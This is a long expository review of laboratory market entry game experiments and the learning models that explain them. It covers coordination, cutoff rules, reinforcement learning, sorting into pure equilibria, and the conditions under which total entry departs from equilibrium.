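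When players could break their word without penalty, they used announcements to scare one another off. They announced entry in 1,372 of 2,000 decisions, and 40 percent of those announcements were false. When breaking their word carried a penalty, players announced entry only 728 times, and 98 percent of those announcements were true. Yet the two groups without the penalty entered 1,001 times, and the two groups with it entered 1,005 times. Sundali and Seale found no significant difference in entry between the two conditions, or between either condition and the 1995 groups, which could not signal.

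Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000), in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, added a second market. In each round a player could stay out or enter one of two markets, whose capacities varied from round to round and were sometimes equal. Matching equilibrium now required the right number of entrants in each market, and an excess in one could come from players who should have entered the other. Rapoport and colleagues again found remarkable coordination in the totals, which equilibrium accounted for.

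This experiment also gives the clearest evidence of cutoff rules. With practice, most players came to enter when the combined capacity of the two markets was above a personal cutoff and to stay out otherwise. They chose between the markets at random, with odds that depended on the difference between the two capacities. Someone with a cutoff of 10 would enter when the capacities were 4 and 8, and would probably pick the market with capacity 8. Choosing the market at random makes sense because the group needs its entrants to spread out, but no entrant has a strong reason to prefer either market. Both pay the same if they fill to capacity.

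### What the individuals did

In Seale and Olson's group with the most uncertain capacity, one player entered 75 times in 100 rounds and another never entered. If all players had used the symmetric mixed equilibrium, nearly all of them would have entered between about 39 and 56 times.

The player with 75 entries nearly followed a cutoff. She stayed out every time the capacity was 2 or 3, entered six times out of ten when it was 5 and nine times out of ten when it was 7, and always entered when it was higher. Other players' choices are harder to understand. One entered nine times out of ten at a capacity of 5 but less often at most of the larger ones. Another entered six times at a capacity of 7 and only once each at 5 and at 9. Neither pattern makes sense as a response to the payoffs, since entering a market with room for 9 was on average no worse than entering one with room for 7. Seale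 and Olson found the same variety in their other sessions and concluded that the strategies "seem to defy classification". Most players shared only a tendency to enter larger markets more often.

A pure equilibrium requires such differences, which *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* also reports, so they are not evidence against every equilibrium. A better test is whether the players chose the better of their two options, which can be checked from the round-by-round counts.

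In the three groups in the table, entrants earned 1.1 points on average, against 1 point for staying out. This is close to the equality that the mixed equilibrium requires, but the average combines two very different results. Players who entered markets with a capacity of 11 or less earned −0.7 on average, 1.7 points less than they would have earned by staying out, while those who entered larger markets earned 2.2. Inexperience does not fully explain the losses, because entrants to the smaller markets still averaged −0.5 in the last 50 rounds.

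Part of the loss came from too many players entering, and part from the fluctuation in entry. With room for 11, an average of 11.2 players entered, but entrants averaged −0.5 points. When 17 players enter, all 17 lose 11 points each, but when 4 enter, only those 4 earn 15 points each. Crowded rounds therefore count for more in the average payoff per entrant, which was lower than average entry alone would suggest.

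The strongest evidence that the wrong people entered comes from another of Seale and Olson's conditions, in which players had different entry fees. Each of the 20 players paid a fixed fee of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points every time they entered, with four players at each level. All players knew the distribution of fees. Two groups played 100 rounds each.

In a pure equilibrium, a player with a fee of 5 can't be in the market while one with a fee of 1 is outside. The high-fee player would do better outside unless entry was at least three below capacity, and then the low-fee player would gain at least 3 points by entering. In the equilibrium where the players with the lowest fees enter, average entry is between 8.0 and 8.4 players per round, depending on what indifferent players do. The two groups averaged 8.3 and 8.7, with correlations between capacity and entry of 0.95 and 0.97, so by the usual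 standards total entry again matched equilibrium.

The entrants themselves were largely the wrong ones:

| Entry fee | Entries by the eight players | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 680 |
| 5 | 204 | 0 |

At capacities of 1, 3 and 5, only players with the lowest fee should have entered, but 112 of the 133 entries came from players with higher fees. Players with a fee of 1 also entered less often than those with a fee of 2, who entered 526 times. With only eight players at each fee level, a few unusually cautious ones could have caused the reversal between these two groups. But they could hardly explain the whole pattern, in which too few low-fee players entered, too many high-fee players did, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

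Sundali and Seale also asked each player to estimate how many would enter after seeing the announcements, and paid 10 cents for an estimate within 1 of the actual number. Capacity itself would have been a very good estimate, and the players had plenty of chances to notice this, but some made wild guesses. In the groups where talk was free, the highest estimate for a market with a capacity of 5 was 19 entrants.

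Players generally chose sensibly given their forecasts, but the forecasts were often wrong. Those who expected entry to be above capacity entered only 28 percent of the time, while those who expected it to be below the equilibrium range entered 75 percent of the time. This pattern is closer to the cognitive hierarchy model than to quantal response equilibrium, which assumes correct beliefs. But a player who forecasts a crowded market and enters anyway fits only a model that also allows for noisy choice.

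### Ochs's criticism

Duffy and Hopkins quote Ochs's objection that the observed totals "are not produced by Nash equilibrium profiles", meaning lists of strategies in which every player is playing a best reply. If Ochs is right, the theory predicts the correct total for a reason that does not apply to these players.

The payoffs by capacity and the entry fees both support him. But the design of the experiments made it hard for individuals to reach equilibrium. The capacity changed every round, and Duffy and Hopkins point out that the strategies needed for an equilibrium change with it, which makes it extremely difficult for players to settle on an equilibrium. A group met each capacity only ten times in 100 rounds. Players who failed under these conditions might still reach equilibrium in a market whose capacity stayed the same.

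Nor is the match in the totals empty. It rules out several ways in which people might plausibly have behaved:

- If players had ignored capacity, entry would have been flat. It rose from 1.0 to 18.2.
- If they had learned to hold back for the good of the group, about half as many would have entered. Perfect cooperation would have earned each player 4.3 points a round on average, but they earned about 1 and showed no sign of moving toward more.
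- If they had all responded to capacity in the same way, the total would have jumped from near 0 to near 20 at some point on the scale. It rose gradually.

A match between total entry and equilibrium does not establish that individuals were choosing best replies or held correct beliefs. Even if the players had been perfectly rational, average entry could not have shown which equilibrium a group had reached.

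The natural reply to Ochs is that many people who would use the theory only need the total. Someone deciding how wide to build a road needs to know how many cars will use it, not which drivers they are or whether each has chosen well. The theory did well by that standard. Even with no information about the players, a prediction that average entry would equal capacity would have been off by less than one player at each of the ten capacities.

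The strength of this reply depends on which total the forecaster needs. Applied to single rounds, the same prediction would have missed by three or more players in 46 of the 300 rounds (about 15%), and in almost a quarter of the rounds with capacities from 5 to 15. The prediction may be accurate enough for designing a road but not for deciding how many staff a bar needs on a given night.

The reply also doesn't address how well the market works. In the groups with entry fees, the average entrant paid a fee of 2.6 points, compared with about 2 in the equilibrium where the players with the lowest fees enter. Competition produced about the right number of entrants but selected them badly, even though economists often take it for granted that competition selects the firms with the lowest costs. This poor selection can't be detected from total entry alone.

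## Learning models and what long experiments show about individuals

A group can reach the equilibrium number of entrants even if its members don't know the market's capacity, its payoff rule or how many others are playing, as long as they tend to repeat choices that have paid them well. In 1995 Alvin Roth and Ido Erev turned this tendency into a simple model of reinforcement learning. The model explains fairly well why total entry reaches equilibrium so quickly. It also implies that a group playing the same game for long enough should end up in a pure equilibrium. The experiments of the 1990s could hardly test this because most of them kept changing the capacity.

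### The reinforcement rule

Each player has two propensities, which are running scores for her two options. Call them q₁ for entering and q₂ for staying out. In every round:

1. She enters with probability q₁/(q₁ + q₂).
2. She receives a payoff.
3. She adds that payoff to the propensity of the option she chose and leaves the other propensity alone.

Duffy and Hopkins gave their subjects a game with six players, a capacity of 2.1, and a payoff of $8 for staying out. A lone entrant earns $10.20, two entrants earn $8.20 each, three earn $6.20 each, and every further entrant lowers the payoff by another $2. Expected entry is between 1.1 and 2.1 in any equilibrium, and exactly two players enter in a pure equilibrium.

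Suppose all six start with both propensities at 20. Each then enters with probability one half, so expected entry is 3, which is too high. Three players enter in each of the first two rounds:

| Player | Round 1 | Chance of entering next | Round 2 | Chance of entering next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | In, $6.20 | 26.2/46.2 = 57% | In, $6.20 | 32.4/52.4 = 62% |
| C | In, $6.20 | 57% | Out, $8 | 26.2/54.2 = 48% |
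| D | Out, $8 | 20/48 = 42% | In, $6.20 | 26.2/54.2 = 48% |
| E and F | Out, $8 | 42% | Out, $8 | 20/56 = 36% |

Expected entry falls from 3 to 2.95 and then to 2.92, although no player has noticed that the market is too full. A and B have twice earned less by entering than they would have by staying out, yet they are now more likely to enter than when they began, because under this rule any positive payoff strengthens the choice that produced it. Expected entry still falls because staying out adds 8 to a propensity and entering adds only 6.20. The six players began identical and now differ purely by chance.

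The rule fails if payoffs are negative, because a propensity below zero doesn't give a sensible probability. Duffy and Hopkins kept their groups small partly to avoid this.

### What players need to know

*Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* tested the model with groups of 12. The payoffs stayed the same throughout a 20-round session, but how much the players knew varied. In line with the model, total entry converged quickly, within about five rounds, even when players did not know the payoff rule and learned only their own earnings.

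Learning and step-by-step reasoning can apparently each produce Kahneman's "magic" without the other. People who don't know that entering pays less when many others enter can't be reasoning about how many others will enter, so the match with equilibrium doesn't require the step-by-step thinking of the cognitive hierarchy model. It doesn't require learning either, since entry also followed capacity in Rapoport's session without feedback.

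The model accounted less well for the effect of information. Duffy and Hopkins note that average entry converged faster when players knew more, but a player who follows the basic rule considers only her own payoffs, so other information should make no difference. The 12-player game could also produce large losses, and Erev and Rapoport had to adjust the rule for players whose propensities would have become negative. Duffy and Hopkins doubt that people make a similar adjustment.

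Twenty rounds were also too few to show how individuals would eventually play. Their entry rates moved closer to the symmetric mixed equilibrium over time, but they switched less often between entering and staying out, which suggests they were settling into fixed choices. In the experiment with two markets, Rapoport and colleagues found that a reinforcement model accounted quite well for both individual and total entry, but only once it combined random choice with deterministic elements.

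### Why learners sort

Averaging over what might happen in a round shows where the rule leads. Suppose a player enters with probability y, and let Q be the sum of her two propensities. If she enters and earns π, her probability of entering rises by about (1 − y)π/Q. If she stays out and earns v, it falls by about yv/Q. She does the former with probability y and the latter with probability 1 − y, so the average change is y(1 − y)(π − v)/Q. The average advantage of entering, π − v, is r(c − 1 − S), where S is the sum of the other players' entry probabilities. Hence

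expected change in y ≈ y(1 − y) × r(c − 1 − S)/Q

The bracket is positive when the others leave room for one more entrant and negative when they don't. If the market is too full for everyone, every player's probability of entering tends to fall, and total entry falls without anyone calculating it. The factor y(1 − y) is zero for someone who always or never enters, because she has no experience of the alternative. Since Q grows with every payoff, learning slows over time.

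In a mixed equilibrium the bracket is zero for every player who randomizes, so on average nobody's probability changes. But this balance is unstable. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the six-player game, everyone enters 22 percent of the time and faces 1.10 other entrants on average. Two small disturbances have opposite effects:

- If all six raise their probability to 27 percent, each faces 1.35 others. The bracket becomes −0.25, so all of them come back down.
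- If one player goes up to 27 percent and another down to 17, the total stays at 1.32. The frequent entrant now faces only 1.05 others, so her bracket is +0.05 and she enters still more. The other player faces 1.15 and enters still less.

A player who enters frequently faces slightly less competition than the others, because she doesn't compete with herself. This small advantage makes the players' entry rates diverge. Those differences can grow when they cancel out in total entry, even though errors in the total correct themselves.

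Duffy and Hopkins prove that this holds for every mixed equilibrium, including those in which only some players randomize. They also find a quantity that can only increase along the average path of learning, which rules out endless cycling. A group of reinforcement learners must therefore settle somewhere, and because the randomness in their choices always moves the group away from a mixed equilibrium, it settles in a pure equilibrium with probability one.

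The theorem requires a capacity that is not a whole number. With a whole-number capacity, one player can remain indifferent between entering and staying out forever, and much less is known about the long-run outcome of learning. Most of the earlier experiments used whole-number capacities. The proof also assumes that players weight every past round equally, although people probably give more weight to recent ones. Duffy and Hopkins cite a result that learning with mild forgetting should lead to nearly the same outcome.

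They obtain a similar result for players who learn by stochastic fictitious play, a more sophisticated method. These players also credit the option they did not take with what it would have paid. Someone who stayed out while one other player entered would add $8.20 to her propensity to enter. To do this, she must know the payoff rule and the number of entrants. These players end up close to a pure equilibrium if they respond sharply enough to differences in payoff.

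The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes, though. In the example, the force that corrects the total is five times as strong as the one that separates two players (0.25 against 0.05). With N players it is N − 1 times as strong, or 19 times in a group of 20. Both forces weaken as propensities build up. If Q grows by about $8 a round and chance plays no part, an error in the total shrinks by nearly two-thirds between round 10 and round 1,000, while a small difference between two players grows by only a fifth. Chance separates players much faster in the early rounds, as the table showed, but an experimenter who stops after 20 rounds still shouldn't expect a pure equilibrium.

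### A hundred rounds with the same capacity

Duffy and Hopkins therefore had nine groups of six Pittsburgh undergraduates play the six-player game for 100 rounds each, always with the same capacity. Three groups played under each of three conditions:

- With limited information, players chose between "X" and "Y" and saw only their own payoff. They didn't know that they were in a game with other people.
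- With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered and what each choice had paid.
- With full information, they also saw what every other player had done, listed by player number.

Reinforcement learners would behave identically in all three conditions. Players using fictitious play need only the aggregate information, because payoffs depend on how many players enter, not on which ones.

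The results for the three groups in each condition were as follows:

| Information | Average entrants, all 100 rounds | Average entrants, last 10 rounds | Players out of six who never varied their choice in the last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.65, 1.92, 2.10 | 1.10, 1.90, 2.30 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Aggregate | 2.13, 2.17, 2.39 | 2.10, 2.30, 3.00 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Full | 2.21, 2.18, 2.20 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 6, 6, 4 |

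Average entry over the whole session was in or near the equilibrium range in every group, and the average furthest above the range was 2.39. Individual behavior differed much more between conditions. One full-information group held a pure equilibrium from round 41 to round 51 and another from round 54 until the end. A second group reached one in round 85 and kept it. The third held one only from round 63 to round 69, and two of its players were still competing for one place in the last ten rounds, when one entered seven times and the other three times.

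No group in the other two conditions settled into a pure equilibrium, although the limited-information groups came fairly close. In all three conditions, players' entry rates began much further from a pure equilibrium than from a mixed one, but by the last ten rounds they were closer to the pure one. This is the direction learning theory predicts, and play moved that way even among people who did not know they were playing a game.

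The learning models were wrong about the effect of information. Players sorted themselves considerably faster when they could see who had entered, information that neither model uses. Knowing only the totals, which fictitious play does use, brought no improvement. Duffy and Hopkins measured how unequally the players shared the entries, using an index that is 0 when all enter equally often and 0.67 in a pure equilibrium. In the last ten rounds it averaged 0.65 with full information, 0.62 with limited information and 0.50 with aggregate information. With only three groups per condition, the lower average under aggregate information may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that better-informed players always coordinate better.

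Identities may matter partly because of reputation. A player who can be recognized may keep entering at a loss to persuade the others to give way. This seems to have happened in the group that settled first, where three players competed for the two places. In rounds 31 to 40, all three averaged $6.20 a round, $1.80 less than they would have made by staying out. Eventually one of them gave up. At a premium of 20 cents a round, the other two would need 90 rounds to recover what they lost in those ten. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case, so deliberate intimidation can't explain the whole effect.

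A simpler possibility is that names make the pattern easier to see. A player who sees the names of the entrants in each of the last ten rounds can tell whether the same two people keep entering, while a player who learns only that two people entered each time can't. If this is the reason, the advantage should fade in large markets, where nobody can keep track of thousands of other drivers or firms.

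Players also seem to have learned in different ways depending on what they could see, and no single learning model accounts for all three information conditions. Duffy and Hopkins estimated how entry depended on two averages, the extra payoff a player had earned when she entered and the extra payoff she had missed when she stayed out. With limited information, the payoff she had earned predicted whether she would enter, as in reinforcement learning. With aggregate or full information, the payoff she had missed predicted entry, and the payoff she had earned added almost no predictive power.

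### When everyone reacts to the last round

Both learning models adjust slowly because a single bad round is only one of many that they take into account. In the worked example, no player's probability changed by more than nine percentage points at a time. Learners who react more strongly can do much worse.

Suppose each of the six players expects the others to repeat their choices from the last round and chooses the best response. One player entered last time. Each of the other five expects to earn $8.20 as the second entrant, so they all enter. The original entrant expects to be alone again and also enters. All six earn 20 cents. In the next round, each player expects the five others to enter, so nobody does. In the round after that, each expects nobody else to enter, so all six do. The group alternates between six entrants and none for as long as the players choose this way.

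Each player responds correctly to the latest figures, but because they all respond alike, the total overshoots each time. With 20 players and a capacity of 11, entry goes from 20 players to none and back to 20. The average of 10 is close to capacity even though no single round is, so it is as misleading as it was for the twenty players who followed one coin toss.

Inertia reduces the swings. If only a quarter of the 20 players reconsider in any round, 8 entrants become 11, which is an equilibrium number, and 12 become 9. Duffy and Hopkins's subjects showed similar restraint. When they knew that at most one player had entered in the last round, between 30 and 40 percent of the group entered in the next. That is about two of the six players, roughly the market's capacity, whereas all six would have entered if they had responded perfectly to the last round.

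Arthur's El Farol simulation of 1994 relied on variety instead. As Polenakis and colleagues describe it, each simulated person has several rules for predicting attendance from past weeks, keeps track of how accurate they have been, and acts on the one that has done best recently. Suppose the bar is pleasant with up to 60 people and attendance in the last three weeks was 40, 75 and 52. Then:

| Forecasting rule | Forecast | Decision |
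|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 52 | Go |
| Average of the last three weeks | 56 | Go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 75 | Stay home |
| As far above 60 as last week was below | 68 | Stay home |

Everybody has seen the same three numbers, but they don't all do the same thing. If 100 people were divided evenly among these rules, 50 would go. "Same as last week" would then have been the most accurate rule, so more people would adopt it. But if too many did, they would all expect 50 and go, the forecast would be badly wrong, and they would abandon the rule.

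Attendance in the simulation averaged close to the threshold but kept fluctuating considerably. Polenakis and colleagues credit the diversity of the rules with preventing regular cycles, but Arthur built that diversity into the simulation. The simulation shows that varied forecasters can keep average attendance near the threshold, but not that a real population will be varied enough to do so. Commuters played by language models have produced regular cycles.

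### A continuous model of the same process

Bou Dagher and colleagues study the long run by describing how propensities to enter are distributed across a whole population, rather than following each player. They derive an equation with two terms for how that distribution changes. The first term moves everybody's propensity in the same direction, in proportion to the gap between the equilibrium probability (c − 1)/(N − 1) and the group's average probability of entering. The second spreads the propensities out, because a player's payoff depends on how many others happen to enter on the same occasion. This spreading continues even after the average reaches the equilibrium probability and the first term falls to zero.

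They prove that players sort over time. The share whose propensities lie in any fixed middle range falls to zero, leaving only people who nearly always enter and people who enter as rarely as the model permits. All players in this model face the same average incentive, and only luck separates them. In Duffy and Hopkins's analysis, by contrast, frequent entrants have a small advantage because they do not compete with themselves.

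They also prove that average entry ends up in the equilibrium range, but under much stricter conditions. Every player must keep some minimum probability of entering, and each round must change propensities only slightly, within a limit that depends on the size of the group and the fourth power of that minimum. With 20 players and a minimum of 10 percent, one entrant more or less could change a player's probability of entering by no more than about 0.0003 percentage points. Students whose habits change visibly within 100 rounds learn far faster than that. Their total entry may well converge too, but this proof doesn't establish that it does.

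Two simplifications also matter. Bou Dagher and colleagues set the payoff for staying out to zero, so staying out is never reinforced, unlike in the worked example. They also assume, without proving it, that players' propensities remain statistically independent. They consider this plausible in large groups, where players affect one another only through the total, but it would be a poor assumption for a population whose members all react to the same news.

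### How long each takes

In both analyses, total entry adjusts first and players sort later. Bou Dagher and colleagues compare the speeds of the two terms in their equation and estimate that the total adjusts 2/h times as fast as players sort, where h is how much one more or one fewer entrant changes a propensity. With h at 0.01, the total would adjust 200 times as fast. They present this as an informal estimate, not as part of the theorem.

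Among people, too, total entry settles before individuals sort into entrants and non-entrants, though the ratio of the two times differs. In the first 50 rounds of Duffy and Hopkins's experiment, average entry was already between 1.8 and 2.4 in all nine groups, against an equilibrium range of 1.1 to 2.1. Only one group had held a pure equilibrium in that time, from round 41 to round 50. The others took until round 63 or 85, or had not settled by round 100. Totals in the 12-player game had converged within about five rounds. Sorting therefore took at least ten times as long as convergence of the total, even with the same few people, an unchanging capacity and a list of who had entered.

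Sorting makes total entry in a single round easier to predict, because the total stops fluctuating only when individuals stop switching between entering and staying out. In the group that sorted first, the standard deviation of total entry was 0.5 over all 100 rounds and zero over the last ten. In a limited-information group whose average had also reached the equilibrium range, the standard deviation was still 0.8 at the end, with an average of only 1.1 entrants.

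## Laboratory experiments in which total entry missed the prediction

In most of the games described so far, all entrants received the same payoff before fees, each extra entrant reduced the others' payoffs by the same amount, and a player could make money as the only entrant. When experimenters changed these conditions, total entry sometimes moved away from the prediction and did not return to it.

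### Players who expect to beat the others

In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), an entrant's payoff depended on her rank. Groups of 12 to 16 people decided whether to enter markets with a capacity of 2, 4, 6 or 8. Entrants ranked within capacity divided $50, with the largest share going to the highest rank, and every lower-ranked entrant lost $10. Ranks were random in some rounds and in others depended on a quiz or a set of puzzles that the players did after making all their entry decisions.

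If m players enter a market with capacity c, and m is at least c, together they earn 50 − 10(m − c) dollars. This total is zero when m = c + 5, so people who expect to rank no better than anyone else should keep entering until there are about five more entrants than the capacity. With a capacity of 4, nine entrants break even as a group, and twelve lose a total of $30.

The entrants' combined profit therefore shows whether too many people entered. When ranks were random, entrants made money on average, which means fewer people entered than the break-even number. Profits were lower when rank depended on skill. In some sessions, the organizers had told recruits that skill at trivia would affect their pay, and entrants in the skill rounds of those sessions lost money on average. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling can't explain the difference.

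Camerer and Lovallo call the cause reference group neglect. People who sign up for a trivia contest because they are good at trivia forget that the others probably signed up for the same reason. Many entrants expected entrants as a group to lose money but expected to make a profit themselves. This stops the negative feedback that normally corrects total entry, because someone who believes that the losses will fall on other people has no reason to stay out of a crowded market. The players also couldn't find out that they were wrong until they took the quiz at the end.

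Grieco and Hogarth dispute the role of overconfidence. They argue that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, whether or not they overrate themselves, and they report an experiment that supports this. They also found reference group neglect. Overconfidence and a preference for such bets affect a forecast of total entry in much the same way, because either one pushes many players in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel.

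### Equilibrium away from capacity

In the early experiments equilibrium entry was always c or c − 1. A group whose members simply treated the announced capacity as a target would have looked as if it had reached equilibrium. Bejerano and Latek (2011), in *Artificial Agents as an Application to Policy Design*, connect Kahneman's impression of magic with this feature of the design. (Bejerano is the same economist as the Bejarano of the entry-fee experiment, and both papers, which are preliminary, describe the same sessions.)

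The experiment separated the two numbers. Seven groups of 12 students each played six blocks of 25 rounds, with the capacity and the fee fixed within each block. With the payoffs described earlier, the predictions were:

| Capacity | Entry fee | Entrants in a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 (a subsidy) | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 or 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 or 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 or 5 |

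Bejarano and Shortle found that entry fell as the fee rose, as predicted. The subsidy barely raised entry, which they attributed to the weak incentive. But the predicted increase was also small, since a subsidy of 1 point adds at most one entrant in the pure-strategy equilibrium.

Bejerano and Latek report that when capacity was certain, groups settled at about one entrant too many, which is a large error where the prediction is 1 or 2. In four of the groups, capacity was uncertain and could be 2 above or 2 below its average. This uncertainty made individuals differ more from one another but hardly changed average entry, much as in Seale and Olson's groups with uncertain capacity.

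Noisy choice could explain excess entry in the smaller market, where equilibrium is far below half of the 12 players, but not in the larger market without a fee, where equilibrium is slightly above half. If players had aimed to fill the market to capacity, entry would have exceeded equilibrium in every condition, from 1 extra entrant with the subsidy to 3 or 4 with the highest fee. The average excess of about one is smaller than this explanation implies, but not by enough to rule it out.

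The groups with unequal entry fees in Seale and Olson provide a better test, because the fees move equilibrium well below capacity in large markets. With room for 19, the 16 players with fees of 1 to 4 should enter. Each receives 1 + 2(19 − 16) = 7 points before the fee, so even those who pay 4 keep 3, against 1 for staying out. A player with a fee of 5 who joined them would receive 5 and keep nothing. The table compares the equilibrium in which the players with the lowest fees enter with the average of the two groups, and with the groups that paid no fees:

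| Capacity | Equilibrium with fees | Average entry with fees | Average entry without fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 7 or 8 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 13 | 11 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| 17 | 14 or 15 | 14.4 | 16.5 |
| 19 | 16 | 16.1 | 18.2 |

At all ten capacities, average entry was within 0.6 entrants of the equilibrium range. If players had aimed to match capacity, entry would have missed that range by about three at the highest capacity. The convenient parameters of the early games may have made the match with equilibrium look more impressive than it was, but they did not cause it. The excess entry in the later experiment needs another explanation.

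### Markets that need a minimum number of entrants

The first firm in a new industry may want competitors, because banks hesitate to lend to an unfamiliar kind of business and good employees hesitate to join one. As more firms enter, the industry comes to be taken for granted, a process that sociologists who study populations of organizations call legitimation. Until then, entry encourages further entry, so choices are strategic complements. Afterwards, the usual competition takes over.

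Seale and Olson built this into the entry game by penalizing entrants whenever too few people entered. One group of 20 needed at least 5 entrants to avoid the penalty, and another needed at least 10. Each group played 100 rounds, ten at each capacity. The averages at the six lowest capacities were:

| Capacity, minimum of 5 | Average entry | Capacity, minimum of 10 | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
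| 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 14 | 13.0 |
| 11 | 12.3 | 15 | 15.1 |

Small markets stayed nearly empty and larger ones filled almost to capacity, with a sudden jump in between. In the second group, one more unit of capacity raised average entry from 2.7 to 13.0. In the standard game, the groups' entry had risen slightly with each increase in capacity.

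An empty market is also an equilibrium here, because a player who enters alone incurs the penalty. With a capacity of 12 and a minimum of 10, equilibrium theory therefore allows either no entrants or about 12, without predicting which will occur. Staying out was consistent with the theory, but a forecast based only on the capacity would have been too high by about 12 entrants.

The market with a capacity of 13 shows how a group can end up in the worse equilibrium. The first time this capacity came up, 10 players entered, just enough to avoid the penalty, and each earned far more than the players who stayed out. The next time, only 8 entered, and they paid the penalty. Over the next eight rounds at this capacity, entry was 4, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0. Chance alone would rarely have caused a shortfall. If all 20 players had entered with the probability that equilibrium prescribes for a market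 of this size without a minimum, fewer than 10 would have entered in only about 8 percent of rounds. But after one shortfall, players had reason to expect another, so fewer of them entered, which caused further shortfalls.

With a capacity of 10, by contrast, exactly 10 people would have had to enter, and they would have earned no more than those who stayed out. Any error would have reduced their earnings, so it made sense to avoid this market.

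The correlation between capacity and entry does not reveal any of this. It averaged 0.93 in the first group and 0.92 in the second, almost the same as in the groups without a minimum. Yet the second group made only 1,002 entries in 100 rounds, compared with the 1,350 to 1,450 it would have made if every market had filled.

### One entrant too many

In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied a new market that only a fixed number of firms could exploit profitably. Each group of six players knew this number and the entry fee. The experimenters varied the number, the fee, and whether groups stayed together or were reshuffled. All three affected how often people entered, but total entry did not converge to equilibrium.

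Under such a limit, as in the El Farol problem, the chance of a crowded market matters to a player, not the average number of entrants. Misjudging that chance can change total entry even if players estimate average entry correctly.

Zwick and Rapoport sorted their players into four types. Some randomized with the probabilities that the symmetric equilibrium requires, some randomized with different probabilities, and some always made the same choice. The largest group adjusted to previous rounds according to a simple principle of strategic reasoning instead of randomizing. The last three types deviated from the equilibrium, and their deviations did not offset one another enough to bring total entry to the predicted level.

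The working paper of the same title attributed the failure to features of the payoffs that made players compete hard to enter the market, and found no sign that players learned to enter less often for the good of the group. Duffy and Hopkins's experiment supports the emphasis on payoffs. Their groups also had six members, but payoffs fell gradually as more players entered. Average entry ended up in or near the equilibrium range in all nine groups, so group size alone can't explain the failure.

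However, total entry can roughly match the prediction even when there is a sharp limit. In the 12-player game to which Camerer and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model, entry rose steadily with capacity despite a similar limit, but unsuccessful entrants earned nothing rather than taking a loss. The size of the penalty may matter as much as how abruptly it applies.

### Pairs that hold back

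Pairs can learn to hold back for everyone's benefit, which the groups of 20 never did. In *It's My Turn . . . Please, After You*, Kaplan and Ruffle (2004) gave each member of a pair a private number from 1 to 5 in every round. A player who stayed out earned nothing. A lone entrant earned her number, and if both entered, each earned a third of her own number. An entrant always earns something, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to enter in all 80 rounds.

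Under that equilibrium a pair earns 2 points a round on average. If the players take turns, they earn 3. If each enters only with a 3, 4 or 5, they earn 2.88, and neither has to give up a valuable opportunity. Kaplan and Ruffle tested 170 students in three conditions and worked out which simple strategy best fitted each player's choices:

| Condition | Entry (equilibrium: 100%) | Players closest to always entering | Players closest to entering on 3, 4 and 5 |
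|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, number revealed afterwards | 67.7% | 13.7% | 62.1% |
| Same partner, number never revealed | 74.4% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| New partner each round, number revealed afterwards | 79.3% | 22.8% | 38.0% |

The most common strategy in every condition was the cooperative cutoff, rather than always entering. Only three pairs in the experiment settled into taking turns. A player who stays out with a low number gives up little, whereas a player who takes turns must sometimes give up a 5. Taking turns also doesn't help unless the partner does it too.

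The possibility of retaliation explains part of this. Cooperation was greatest when partners stayed together and could see each other's numbers, because a player who entered with a 1 could expect the other to do the same. Entry rose as the end approached and there was less time to retaliate. But players who met a new partner every round could not retaliate, and they still entered on a 1 only 31 percent of the time. Kaplan and Ruffle suggest that people may hold back simply because others would see them acting selfishly.

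Kaplan and Ruffle's game differs from Rapoport's in its payoffs as well as its number of players. A second entrant still makes money, so a player who stays out is deliberately giving up profit, and the partner can recognize this. In a market with 20 players who see only total entry, nobody can tell who stayed out as a favour and who expected too many others to enter. Kaplan and Ruffle leave open whether more than two firms could cooperate in their game.

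### Forty games chosen at random

Researchers usually choose the games they study, and their choice can make a theory look better or worse than it is. In 2010 Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth avoided this by drawing games at random. They published the results of 40 four-player entry games and invited other researchers to submit models to predict behaviour in a new set drawn the same way.

An entrant received 10 points, minus k points for every entrant, plus the result of a gamble that averaged zero. Some gambles were small, while others could add or subtract 80 points or more. Staying out was safer and averaged zero points. The organizers told the 120 players nothing about the payoff rule, but after each of the 50 rounds, each player saw what she had earned and what she would have earned from the other choice.

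The break-even number of entrants is 10/k. With k at 2 it is 5, so all four players should enter, while at 7 the market has room for only one. Grouping the 40 games by k gives the following entry rates for the last 25 rounds:

| Cost of each entrant (k) | Symmetric equilibrium | Observed entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% |
| 6 | 22% | 41% |
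| 7 | 14% | 36% |

Across all the games, players chose to enter 54 percent of the time, close to the predicted 51 percent. But they entered too little when the market had plenty of room and too much when it had little. Quantal response predicts errors of this kind.

Equilibrium predicted entry in individual games poorly. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 19 percentage points, compared with 20 points for predicting 50 percent entry in every game. The correlation between equilibrium and observed entry was nevertheless 0.81.

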